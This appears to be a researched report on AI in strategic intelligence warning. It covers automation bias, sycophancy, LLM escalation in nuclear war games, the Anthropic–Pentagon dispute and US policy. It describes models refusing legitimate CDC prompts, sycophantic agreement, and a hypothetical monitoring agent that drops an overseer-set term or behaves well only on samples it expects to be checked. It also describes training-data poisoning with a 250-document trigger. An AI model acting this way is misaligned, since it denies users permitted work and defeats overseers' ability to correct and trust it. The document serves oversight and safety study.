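This meets Davis's standard for strategic warning, because the notice came before any known attack and was specific enough for people to change their plans. But the warning came from company researchers, who measured what their models could do and chose to report it. The NSA did not discover the danger, and no AI system forecast it. The months of secrecy also had a downside, since anyone who would have switched sooner kept sending messages in the old codes.

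VandeHei adds that the NSA sometimes slows the release of new models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it. His account relies on unnamed sources and gives no examples, so it is hard to know whether the government gave orders or made requests that companies thought it wise to accept.

### Fewer people, few results and a break-in

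The agencies are taking on this work after losing staff. The NSA lost about 2,000 people in 2025 through dismissals, resignations and early-departure offers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say*. That is roughly 5% of the 39,000 civilian and military employees listed in a 2024 document from the state of Maryland. The agency also had no permanent director for most of the year, after the White House fired General Timothy Haugh in April. By September 2026 it was "begging" former staff to come back, according to Francis (2026) in *Trump's Spy Agency 'Begging' Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul*.

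A 5% loss would be easy to absorb if it were spread evenly, but people with AI and security skills can most easily find better-paid work elsewhere. Nakasone said that half of the government's national security workforce is over 50, only 10% is under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately. Those near retirement include many of the experienced people needed to check a model's output.

Outsiders can't tell whether the new units are making up for these losses. The NSA and CIA have announced structures, budgets and partners, but no recall, precision or Brier scores for the AI they use. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a published miss rate for Chinese ships would help the Chinese navy. Secrecy is harder to justify for tests on old cases that no longer matter. The British institute shows that a government body can publish a result in detail, including a setup error, without giving attackers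 instructions.

In November 2026 the CIA and ODNI discovered that hackers had breached a system their analysts use for open-source intelligence. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) cites a source who said the exposure was limited and did not involve classified information or networks. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites another source who said the agencies had resolved the disruption. *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it was not clear who was responsible or exactly what they took. Earlier intrusions had hit the FBI twice and the NSA once.

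The data in such a system is mostly news, commercial satellite pictures and other material that anyone could buy. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the system is valuable to an adversary because the analysts' searches reveal their priorities and blind spots. These systems are also hard to protect because they have to stay connected to the public internet.

AI agents could make a breach like this much more damaging. An agent that answers the same list of warning questions every morning leaves a record of what the agency fears, which indicators it watches and how worried it is. A planner in Beijing who obtained that record would know which preparations to hide. An intruder who could also alter the data might feed the agents false reports, though there is no sign that this happened in November. Agencies could keep the questions on a classified network and bring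 public data in through a one-way link, or hide the real searches among thousands of decoys. AI could easily generate the decoys, but they would have to be realistic enough to fool an adversary who also has AI.

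## How AI output can distort judgement in a crisis

A warning system can mislead the people who rely on it even when no one has tampered with it. In March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), their combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but they rejected its output under extreme stress.

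Psychologists call the Patriot crew's error *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Vincennes crew's error was *algorithm aversion*, or rejecting a machine's output that should be trusted. Training that reduces one may not reduce the other.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use AI advice in a simple military task. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft before answering. In most rounds, they could change their answer after seeing a recommendation from either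 an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. How often they did so after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI:

| Measure of AI background | Lowest scorers | Peak | Highest scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (a short quiz) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
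| Experience (coding, using AI products) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little knowledge relied on the AI most, and the best informed relied on it least. However, the right-hand column covers only the 25 participants who answered both quiz questions correctly. Participants also got just 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50%. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the experiment is better evidence of when people defer to AI than of how trained staff make mistakes.

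Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference. Skill may explain some of it too, because the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the comparison group 52%. The comparison adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

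The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than trust, but that figure is probably an artefact. The number of trials in the analysis matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. Rejecting correct advice in 45% of all trials would therefore mean rejecting it almost nine times out of ten when it was given. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

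Neither experiment covered the most important error in warning, which is missing a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Because wars are rare, a warning system could correctly predict peace for ten years, and its users would get used to not checking it.

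### Agreement that is not confirmation

An official who doubts one source will usually look for a second. The second source helps less if it could be wrong for the same reason as the first.

Suppose the chance of an attack this season is 2%. A tool raises an alarm in 80% of the seasons when an attack is coming and in 20% of those when none is. One alarm raises the probability of an attack to about 8%. If three such tools make their errors independently, three alarms raise it to 57%. If all three run on the same model and use the same news report, the probability stays at about 8%, because the second and third alarms add no information.

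Intelligence agencies mistook repeated claims for independent confirmation long before they had language models. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball falsely told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His claims reached American analysts in about 100 separate reports. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the United Nations that four sources had described the laboratories. Curveball was the main one, and American intelligence had already labelled another a fabricator. AI could create this false appearance of agreement much faster, because it can turn one rumour into a dozen summaries within hours, each of which another tool can find and cite.

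Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than it might seem to. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so chance would produce a match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

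On some subjects, different AI models give nearly the same advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models whether countries such as South Korea, Ukraine and Iran should seek nuclear weapons. Each model advised against it in at least 99% of cases, and no two models differed significantly. That may be good advice, but a minister who consulted all eight would hear the same opinion from each. An analyst who used them to simulate South Korea's leaders might never see the argument that could persuade a real president to build a bomb.

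Models can also repeat the user's own opinion. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found this tendency in all five of the AI assistants they tested. Claude 1.3, an old model, wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned its answers. Current models are probably better, but no agency has published a test of its own. The danger is greatest when the question contains a conclusion. If one analyst asks why a Chinese exercise might be cover for an attack and another asks why it is obviously routine, each will get several good reasons.

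### What the KGB asked for

The Soviet Union built a warning system with much the same weakness. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed conference that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began Operation RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Their officers abroad had to look for signs that NATO had decided to strike first.

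Much of the public account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for MI6. In February 1983 Moscow instructed his station to count the lit windows and parked cars at government buildings at night. It also told the station to watch for changes at blood donor centres, including changes in the price of blood, although British donors are not paid.

Gordievsky said that most officers in London did not believe an attack was coming. But Moscow wanted signs of one, and an officer who found none risked looking idle or disloyal. So officers reported things they had really seen, such as ministry windows lit at night, and Moscow took the reports as support for its fears and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service and had to contribute to the work, called it a waste of time in his memoirs.

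Long lists of indicators make this worse. A KGB catalogue from later in the 1980s had 292 of them. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary month, an average of about 15 would appear each month even if no attack was being prepared. Grabo's method of listing indicators has the same weakness unless analysts also record how often each sign appears when no attack follows.

The KGB also used a computer model, which weighed about 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data, according to a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It scored Soviet strength against a fixed American score of 100, and its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or more. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. People who already feared an attack had chosen the data and the weights, so even correct arithmetic could have produced a misleading score.

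In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and American intelligence later reported that some had loaded nuclear bombs. Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was, and the most important files in Moscow remain closed. The 1990 review concluded that the United States may have put relations on a "hair trigger", and Nate Jones, who collected many of the declassified documents, also considers the danger real. A 1984 American estimate, however, had found that Soviet leaders did not expect war soon. Simon Miles argues in a 2020 article, based on archives from the former Soviet bloc, that Soviet commanders knew they were watching an exercise and that RYaN was not yet fully working.

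If Miles is right, RYaN did not bring the world close to war in 1983 and was mainly an expensive way to collect bad evidence. There is better evidence that it distorted reporting than that it nearly caused a war, since Gordievsky and Wolf, on opposite sides of the Cold War, both described the pressure to report signs of attack. An AI agent will also find such signs if its developers reward it for finding them.

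### Planted evidence

NATO did nothing to mislead RYaN, but a determined adversary can do a lot to mislead a warning system. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy equipment to convince Germany that the main invasion would come at Calais. German analysts saw that several kinds of source agreed, but the Allies controlled all of them. Human review did not expose the deception, partly because the German high command already expected an attack at Calais.

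An adversary can distort AI output mainly by planting false reports where an AI agent will find them when it searches, or by corrupting the data a model learns from. Palmieri and colleagues found research on poisoning databases of cyber threats and on false information spreading among open-source investigators.

The Pravda network, a group of Russian websites, is the best-known attempt to influence chatbots. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 and had few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test later that year and found a rate of 5%. In their test, chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that reliable outlets had not covered. This is less reassuring for a warning unit than for an ordinary user, because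 early signs of a crisis often come from places that reliable outlets do not cover.

Corrupting a model's training takes less material than researchers had assumed. In 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 documents planted in the training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was roughly the same for small models and for ones twenty times larger. But gibberish is easy to notice, and the experiment did not show that an attacker could shift a model's judgement about a subject such as Taiwan with so few documents.

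There is little evidence on whether human reviewers catch deception that has already passed through an AI system. The nearest research concerns deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings and videos). In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled the results of 56 papers and found that people correctly told real from fake about 56% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Most were members of the public with no tools. Trained analysts should do better, because they can find out who first posted a video and compare it with satellite pictures.

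Analysts lose some of their advantage in spotting fake reports if they see only a summary. An odd phrase, a wrong date or a newly created account often reveals that a report is fake, and a summary leaves out these details. An agency could reduce the problem by showing the original next to the summary and requiring analysts to open it before they cite it.

### Models in simulated nuclear crises

A model's advice may also push its users towards force. Kenneth Payne of King's College London is concerned that governments already use such systems for "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists", though he told Axios that nobody is proposing to let a chatbot launch missiles (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

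In an early experiment in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, play the leaders of eight invented countries. Most of the models escalated in sudden, unpredictable jumps, and a few arms races ended in nuclear strikes. The game was simple, and the models are now obsolete.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a more demanding game. Two models led rival nuclear powers and moved at the same time. On every turn each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Three models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

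| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened an all-out strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), understates this result by describing the 95% as the share of games with nuclear threats. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing. After one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

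Deadlines had a large effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time. When the scenario set a final turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. A safety test without a deadline would have made the model look much more restrained than it was.

Some of this violence came from the rules. Aggression tended to win, a loss on the last turn was final, and players faced no consequences after the game ended. Some of the instructions also encouraged boldness, for example by telling a player that "this opportunity may not come again".

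A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, focuses on a rule meant to represent the fog of war. Each nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of going wrong, and an accident always made it one to three steps *more* severe. There were 46 accidents. They caused two of the three all-out wars, both of them GPT-5.2's, so the 14% in the table doesn't measure what that model chose. Payne reports this, but elsewhere he still describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go to all-out war. The critique is right about all-out war, but it does little to explain the tactical strikes, which were too common for a few dozen accidents to account for.

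Panda and Reddie (2026) object more broadly in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that governments hold war games to learn how people reason under pressure, and a game between two models provides data only about models. They also offer a plausible reason for the escalation. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and the doubts officials express in private rarely reach a model's training data.

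Jensen and colleagues instead wrote 76 short crisis scenarios with no opponent to beat, and asked each of their eight models to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to nuclear use. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast with Payne's results probably comes more from the set-up than from the choice of models. An agency would therefore learn little about its own system from either study, and would need to test that system with its own prompts, documents and deadlines.

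The recommendations were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24%, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. If a model gives a nuclear answer one time in five, and three officials each ask it once, there is a 49% chance that at least one will get that answer. An agency could choose settings that make a model's answers vary less, but it still wouldn't know whether the answers were good.

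The models' recommendations also varied with the country they were advising. On average across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States in otherwise identical situations. This may reflect the countries' different doctrines rather than bias. A quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But an analyst who asks a model what North Korea will do could mistake the country's reputation for evidence about the current crisis. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, so nobody knows whether people would have been calmer.

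Models can also err in the other direction. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic war game with NATO defence attachés in which an AI playing Russia tended to behave too rationally and could underrate leaders' psychology, the regime's interests and political volatility. A simulated Putin with the same fault would have confirmed the French misjudgement of early 2022.

### An agent that watches for bomb threats

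*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) works through how an AI agent could fail in an intelligence agency. It uses a method from the engineering of safety-critical systems. An engineer draws the system as a loop in which controllers receive feedback and act to keep the system safe. The engineer then asks what would happen if a controller failed to take an action, took it needlessly, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. The case is hypothetical and the method gives no probabilities, so the analysis can show how the system might fail but not how often.

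In one example, an agency has legal access to the chat groups of terrorism suspects. An AI agent reads the conversations, using the internet and other intelligence, and flags any in which someone is planning a bombing. A human officer acts on the flags. Overseers read samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the flags with threats they learn about in other ways. They can update the agent, make it more or less sensitive, or add and remove terms that trigger a flag. The harm to avoid is a bomb going off in a crowded place after the agent missed the plot.

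Several of the failures begin with people. Overseers may miscalculate the agent's error rate, or depend on the agent so much that they keep using it after it makes mistakes. They may add a keyword that changes how the agent treats unrelated conversations. Approval for an update may take weeks, while the plotters change their code words in a day.

Other failures begin with the agent, and some of these look identical from outside. Suppose an agent stops flagging a term on its overseers' list. It may have learned that the term produces hundreds of false alarms and that other patterns predict plots better, in which case forcing it to flag the term would make a missed bomb more likely. Or it may have absorbed false information online and now treat one group as harmless whatever its members write, which would need correcting. To tell which is true, the overseers need to find out whether the conversations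 it ignored were dangerous, because the agent is disregarding the same instruction in both cases.

Random sampling is a slow way to find out whether unflagged conversations contain real plots. If one plot is hidden among 100,000 unflagged conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including it. Barrett and colleagues add that the agent could predict which conversations the overseers will check and behave well only on those.

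A better check is to plant realistic threats among the real conversations and count how many the agent flags. Airports test their staff this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A hundred planted plots would give a fair estimate of recall within weeks. But they would resemble plots the agency had already imagined, and a capable agent might learn to recognise them as tests.

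### Which safeguards help

Stating uncertainty is the easiest safeguard. In the aircraft experiment, some participants were told that the advisory system had "undergone extensive testing" and others that it was still in testing. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often for the tested system, while the comparison group from the public responded almost the same way to both. Trained people can therefore use such information, but here it didn't make them more accurate because the advice was equally likely to be right under either label. An agency that labels a system "tested" without checking its accuracy would likewise increase reliance on its advice without improving judgement.

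A model's stated doubts are weaker protection. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and, on the same turn, threatened an all-out nuclear strike. An official who reads a careful paragraph about risk may assume that the recommendation below it takes the risk into account.

A second analysis can be very effective as a check if it is independent of the first. On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites, had not confirmed them. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. An AI warning could be checked independently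 by a person working from the original documents, or by a system with different data. A second chatbot reading the same reports would probably repeat the first one's error.

The second team also has to be free to conclude that a threat is either larger or smaller than the first team judged. In 1976 the CIA invited a group of outside experts, called Team B, to reassess Soviet strength. Officials had picked people who already thought the agency was too complacent, and Team B found a greater threat. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice as many as the Soviets actually had that year.

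Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, are the natural remedy for planted evidence. A red team could insert false reports into an agent's sources and measure how many reach the final assessment, first without human reviewers and then with them. Comparing the two results would provide the missing evidence on whether human review works. A team whose only job is to argue with the analysts is less promising, since Israel had one when Hamas's attack surprised it in October 2023.

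The remaining safeguard is to have analysts record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, so the cadets' 8% error rate already includes any benefit from it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms without this safeguard, alongside a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Reading mammograms is much harder than matching the shape of a wing, so seeing the suggestion first explains only part of the difference between the radiologists' results and the cadets'.

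Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2021, with 199 people and a task about food and nutrition. Before seeing the AI's advice, some participants had to commit to an answer, wait, or ask for the advice. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants also least liked the designs that helped them most, so an agency that chooses software by asking its analysts what they prefer may choose a less effective design.

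Recording a judgement takes time, which may be short in a crisis. Bailey (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization*, doubts that any human check can last as AI systems become faster and more connected. This is a serious problem for missile defence, where the Patriot crew had a minute, but much less of one for strategic warning, where an analyst assessing the risk of a blockade over the next year can spare ten minutes to write down a probability. The agency would then have the analyst's figure, the AI's figure and eventually the outcome for every question. After a few hundred questions, it could work out whether its analysts improve their forecasts when they change their minds.

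## Who sets the limits on use: governments and the companies that supply the models

Safeguards like these take time and money, so an agency is unlikely to adopt them all unless it is required to. Apart from the law, the president's rules and the model suppliers' terms limit what American agencies may do with AI. In 2026 the two came into open conflict.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

In October 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security. The framework published with it banned some uses, listed "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

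The banned uses included tracking people solely because they had exercised a constitutional right. An agency also could not issue an intelligence report based entirely on AI output without warning the reader. High-impact uses included labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their safety or liberty. Before using AI for that, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, benefits and risks, check the quality of the data and test the system in realistic conditions.

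The framework would have classed a system like SKYNET as high-impact. It would not have banned the system, but the NSA would have had to record that it had tested it on seven couriers. The weak point was that the agency that wanted the system also wrote the assessment, and its own chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that interfered with critical operations.

President Trump replaced all this on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars":

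- **Adoption.** Agencies must get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should use commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs.
- **Assurance.** Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable (people can shape how they behave) and controllable (people can monitor and correct them). Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system, disable it, degrade it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.
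- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads answer for this.

| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A list of specific acts | Three broad categories |
| High-impact uses | Listed, with assessment and testing first | Left to a later policy |
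| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary, through a civilian standards body | Mostly by the security agencies, as a condition of contracts |
| Waivers | Excuse an agency from a safeguard | Excuse a supplier from losing its contract |
| Suppliers' control over systems | No comparable rule | No power to disable or alter them without approval |

The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance is already illegal. The word "unauthorized" also requires that somebody approve the surveillance. Biden's list was more useful to an inspector, who could check whether an agency had done anything on it.

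As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the four pillars. The requirement also applies to subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

It is unclear which conduct this covers. A company that could switch off a model remotely would clearly violate the assurance pillar, but one whose contract only forbids certain uses is a harder case, because it can't physically prevent them, although it could sue or refuse to supply the next version. NSPM-11 does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses", so an agency that wanted to keep such a supplier could read the clause narrowly. The law firm Crowell, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the pillars to become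 contract requirements, and the wording of those requirements will probably determine which conduct is covered.

### What the autumn documents were meant to settle

NSPM-11 left much of the detail to documents due on two dates:

| Due 3 September 2026 | Due 3 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revised directive on autonomous weapons | Faster procedures for buying models |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | Joint strategy on AI risk and security |
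| Classified annex | Standard methods for testing AI |
| Plan for computing power | Shared data and models across agencies |

It is unclear whether all of these have appeared. The annex is intentionally secret, and the agencies have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate", so the public may never see some of the rules that matter most for intelligence.

The new policy on national security systems could replace Biden's framework. NSPM-11 cancelled NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" immediately but gave officials 90 days to write the new policy. In the meantime, agencies had to rely on the law, their own internal rules and four general pillars. The new policy is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies, which also have a high-impact category and require testing and impact assessments, but only "to the extent appropriate". Following those rules closely would restore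 much of what Biden's framework required, but that qualifier allows officials to restore almost none of it.

The Committee on National Security Systems, which Trump re-established by order in June, co-wrote the policy. The same order made the NSA's director the national manager for these systems, according to *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026). The director also helps write the testing methods. The NSA has the expertise for this, but it would be helping to set the tests for AI that it wants to use.

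### Speed, rights and trust

In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House gives two main reasons for the change. It says NSM-25 burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single suppliers. In the memorandum, Trump adds that competitors use AI for war and spying with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

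The worry about single suppliers is reasonable, but there is less public evidence that NSM-25 slowed adoption. Intelligence and defence agencies adopted Anthropic's Claude models while the memorandum was in force. The best-documented delay, the 18 months of vetting before Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance, came from the ordinary clearance process.

EPIC, a privacy group, objects that NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect rights but includes almost no instructions for doing so. That was a fair description in June, and whether it still is depends on the new policy. EPIC also notes that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American *citizens*, while constitutional and privacy protections extend to many noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum can't repeal those protections, so the wording matters mainly if officials copy it into the rules that analysts follow.

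The two assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, both by experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, are more favourable. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government is trying to manage its dependence on technology it did not design and cannot replicate. He considers the requirement that systems be reliable and controllable precise, but thinks it will matter only if the agencies develop ways to check that systems meet it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and one of the researchers behind the aircraft experiments, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He questions whether this administration will respect the checks that make human accountability work.

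EPIC and Horowitz differ partly in emphasis. Both memorandums make people responsible for what AI does, but Biden's framework also told those people what to do before they switched a system on. Officials who have to answer for bad results may still skip tests that aren't required.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

Suppliers can train a model to refuse some requests, run monitoring software that can detect harmful use and sometimes interrupt it, and set a usage policy that lists what customers agree not to do. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these three limits for Claude.

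A model's built-in refusals can block legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, has weaker monitoring, which can't block anything and records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. Its usage policy relies on the customer's compliance, because Anthropic can't directly see what the Pentagon does with the model and has no technical means of enforcing the terms.

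By January 2026 that policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic its clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI allow any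 lawful use.

The two men met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

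Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March.

The designation's legal effect was narrower than announced. Government lawyers later told a court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a tool for writing software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

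Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote the four-page memo that justified the label. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and had become hostile in the press. He objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked those questions to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

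The "approval role" is the most serious of these charges. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If so, Anthropic meant the offer as flexibility, but an officer could hardly be expected to call the company during a missile attack. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

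### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. By then the government had retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only remaining ground was that officials did not trust the company. Lin concluded that they had punished it for criticising them, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

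The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. The court weighed one company's possible financial losses against a judge's interference in military procurement "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one.

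Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the ruling on the second law, from 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority therefore considered motive irrelevant, saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. A deployed model may stay unchanged, they said, but the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

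The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. In her view, the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

The majority's worry about the next version has some basis. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, but a test can miss behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden. The same worry applies to every supplier, however. All of them shape their models through training, so on the majority's reading any of them could qualify as a risk, and the defence secretary would choose which to exclude. The industry association CCIA makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), which argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of where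 they stand.

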